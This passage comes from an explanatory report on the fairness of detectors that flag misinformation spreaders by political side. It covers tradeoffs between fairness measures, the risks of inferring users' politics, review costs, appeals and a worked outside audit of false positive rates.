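| Y at 60 | 90% | 180 | 1,070 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 14% |
| Y at 88 | 50% | 100 | 56 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 64% |

A threshold of 70 for Y gives both groups the same false positive rate, 60 gives them the same share of flags, and 88 gives them the same precision. Each threshold leaves the other two measures unequal.

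A better detector would not solve this unless it never flagged a non-spreader. If X and Y had the same number of flags and the same precision, they would also have the same number of wrong flags. But X has 9,000 non-spreaders and Y has 9,800, so a smaller share of Y's non-spreaders would be wrongly flagged.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result about scores that predict reoffending. If two groups have different base rates and the score has equal precision in both, then either the false positive rates or the shares of missed cases must differ. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that the groups can still have equal recall and equal precision, but only if their false positive rates differ.

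### Which measure should be equal?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right fairness measure depends on what a flag triggers. For a screening test that leads to further review, equal shares of missed cases across groups may matter most. For a detention decision, equal false positive rates matter most, because a false positive means someone is detained without good reason. By that reasoning, a platform that suspends flagged accounts should worry most about false positive rates, while one that only sends posts to fact-checkers sooner could focus on recall.

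*Fairness in machine learning (2020)* argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. A group's rate depends on what share of its non-spreaders resemble spreaders, so one group's rate can be higher than another's even when the same score means the same risk in both. A platform that equalized the rates with separate thresholds would treat two people with identical scores differently because of their politics. This objection is strong when the score reflects what people did, but weaker for a link-based detector, where a non-spreader may get a high score only because of whom they follow.

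The usual fairness measure in graph research also has a problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed "equal opportunity", which requires equal treatment among the people who merit the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. On a social network, the good outcome is to be left alone and non-spreaders merit it, so the natural equivalent is an equal false positive rate. The studies by Neo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues instead apply the formula to the anomalies, so they measure whether the detector catches spreaders equally often on each side.

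### Thresholds require knowing everyone's politics

To apply a threshold of 70 to one side and 88 to the other, a platform must assign every account to a side. Few people state their politics in a form a platform can use, so the platform would have to infer them.

Leaving politics out of the final rule does not remove the need to predict people's politics. When a person's group is unknown, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification (2024)* has to train a model to predict it from the other data.

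The platform will sometimes infer the wrong group. If it mistakes a non-spreader in Y for a member of X, their chance of being wrongly flagged rises from 0.6% to 5%. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information (2019)* gives conditions under which correcting with imperfect group labels still reduces bias, but a platform would need to check that its own errors meet them. Spreaders could also try to change which threshold applies to them, for example by following a few politicians from the other side.

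Matching both recall and false positive rates across political sides can be even harder to explain to users. Hardt and colleagues' method may need random thresholds, so one person could be flagged while another on the same side with the same score is not. Equalizing only one of the two rates avoids the randomness.

These drawbacks seem too serious for a routine moderation system. A list of every user's inferred politics would be valuable to a government or a hacker, and European law treats such data as sensitive. An audit needs the same inferences for only a few hundred or a few thousand accounts, and the auditor can delete them afterwards.

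### Labels from both sides

The remaining remedies change how people use the detector. One is to take the labels from raters on both political sides, which addresses the suspicion that fact-checkers lean left. *FACTors (2025)* used a language model to estimate the slant of fact-checking organizations from their reports, and found that more lean left than right, although a significant number lean right. This is fairly weak evidence of bias because the model judged only the text. A fact-checker who mostly debunks false claims by conservatives may sound liberal even if their work is accurate.

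Balancing means averaging the ratings within each party, then averaging the two results. Suppose 60 Democrats rate a site 80 on average and 40 Republicans rate it 30 on average. The plain average is 60, which just passes a cut-off of 60, but the balanced average is 55, which fails.

Balanced labels may not shrink the gap much, since the sharing gap in the 2020 election study remained large even when only Republicans' ratings were used. Their main benefit is that the side that fares worse under them has less reason to reject them. They may be less accurate on little-known sites.

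### Human review

Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn against using any of their detectors without human review. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, the detector flagged 104 spreaders and 999 other people. If a reviewer read each flagged account's posts and judged 90% of each group correctly, about 94 spreaders and 100 other people would remain flagged.

| | Spreaders penalized | Others penalized | Precision |
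|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 104 | 999 | 9% |
| One reviewer | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 84 | 10 | 89% |

One careful reviewer is not enough, because non-spreaders far outnumber spreaders among the flagged accounts. The last row applies only if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. Two people with the same politics may well misjudge the same accounts, so it would be better to choose reviewers with different politics and hide each account's name, profile and connections from them.

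Reviewing each of the 1,103 flagged accounts once, at ten minutes per account, takes about 184 hours. At the same rates, a platform with 100 million accounts would need about 184,000 hours of review, or roughly 100 people working full-time for a year.

### Smaller penalties, notice and appeals

Limiting what a flag can do has a much smaller downside. A platform could use flags only to decide whose posts fact-checkers read first, so a wrong flag would waste a few minutes of a checker's time without harming the user. It could also reduce the reach of only those posts that link to low-credibility sources, whereas Facebook's penalty for repeat sharers covered everything they posted. Flags could expire after a few months unless the account's newer posts justify them. The downside is that prolific spreaders would keep most of their audience, particularly for false claims without links.

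Notice and appeal can correct mistakes that reviewers miss, and platforms in Europe must already provide both for many penalties. But a platform should not use the number of successful appeals to measure bias, because people on one side may appeal more often. If it wrongly flagged 400 people on each political side, and half of those on one side and a quarter on the other appealed successfully, the first side would have 200 successful appeals and the other 100. Notices that explain flags also help spreaders learn how to avoid them.

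### Publishing error rates

Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone using similarity-based detectors report and audit errors by community. Error rates are easiest to compare when the detector's overall recall is fixed, as it was in TeleTwin.

Published rates should come with the underlying counts. TeleTwin has only eight Israeli channels, for example, so the true rate behind the 62.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. The labels for each perspective should also be published, because people may contest some of them.

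The test data should contain a realistic share of spreaders. *GAD in the Wild (2026)* tested detectors on a Twitter graph where 6.66% of accounts were anomalies, then reduced that share to 0.1%. The graph is apparently the one that Neo and colleagues built. GCNAE kept an AUC above 0.9, but its recall fell from 28.5% to zero. DOMINANT's recall was 2.13%, which equals one spreader out of 47. Only AHFAN did well. Its perfect score at 0.1% is hard to believe on such noisy data and may mean that the labels leaked into its input.

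### An audit an outsider could run

An outside reviewer could measure false positive rates without labeling a whole platform. Almost no users are spreaders, so the reviewer mainly needs to read flagged accounts.

1. **Choose the failure number.** Before receiving any data, publish the ratio between the two sides' false positive rates at which the detector fails. Also publish what counts as a spreader and what a flag triggers. The reviewer should defend the number, and a lower one makes sense if flags lead to suspension.
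2. **Draw two random samples from the live platform.** One comes from all accounts and the other from flagged accounts. Neither should balance spreaders against non-spreaders.
3. **Estimate politics for the sampled accounts only.** Use at least two methods, keep the accounts on which they agree, and report how many dropped out.
4. **Label the flagged accounts by reading their posts.** Use raters from both sides who do not know an account's inferred politics or connections. Include false claims without links, and do not count people who share a claim to refute it.
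5. **Calculate the two rates.** Scale the wrong flags in the sample up to the whole platform, and divide by each side's estimated number of accounts.
6. **Repeat with each side's raters alone.** If the result changes from pass to fail, the raters' politics affect the verdict.
7. **Publish the counts, the margins of error and the verdict.**

For example, suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and flags 1,103 of them. Based on the sample of all accounts, an estimated 40% lean right and 60% lean left. Raters check 400 of the flagged accounts and find 220 right-leaning and 145 left-leaning non-spreaders. Multiplying by 1,103 ÷ 400 gives about 607 wrongly flagged accounts on the right and 400 on the left. The false positive rates are about 607 ÷ 40,000 = 1.5% and 400 ÷ 60,000 = 0.7%, a ratio of 2.3.

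With samples this small, the true ratio is probably between 1.8 and 2.8, a range that does not account for errors in the estimates of people's politics. The detector would fail if the reviewer had set the limit at 1.5 but pass at 3. A limit of 1.25 would require more than 400 flagged accounts, because even a detector with equal rates could show a ratio of 1.2 by chance.

This audit does not measure recall. At a rate of 0.13%, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only about 13 spreaders, too few to compare the two sides. A reviewer could instead look for spreaders among accounts that shared links to low-rated sites, but would miss those who spread false claims without links.
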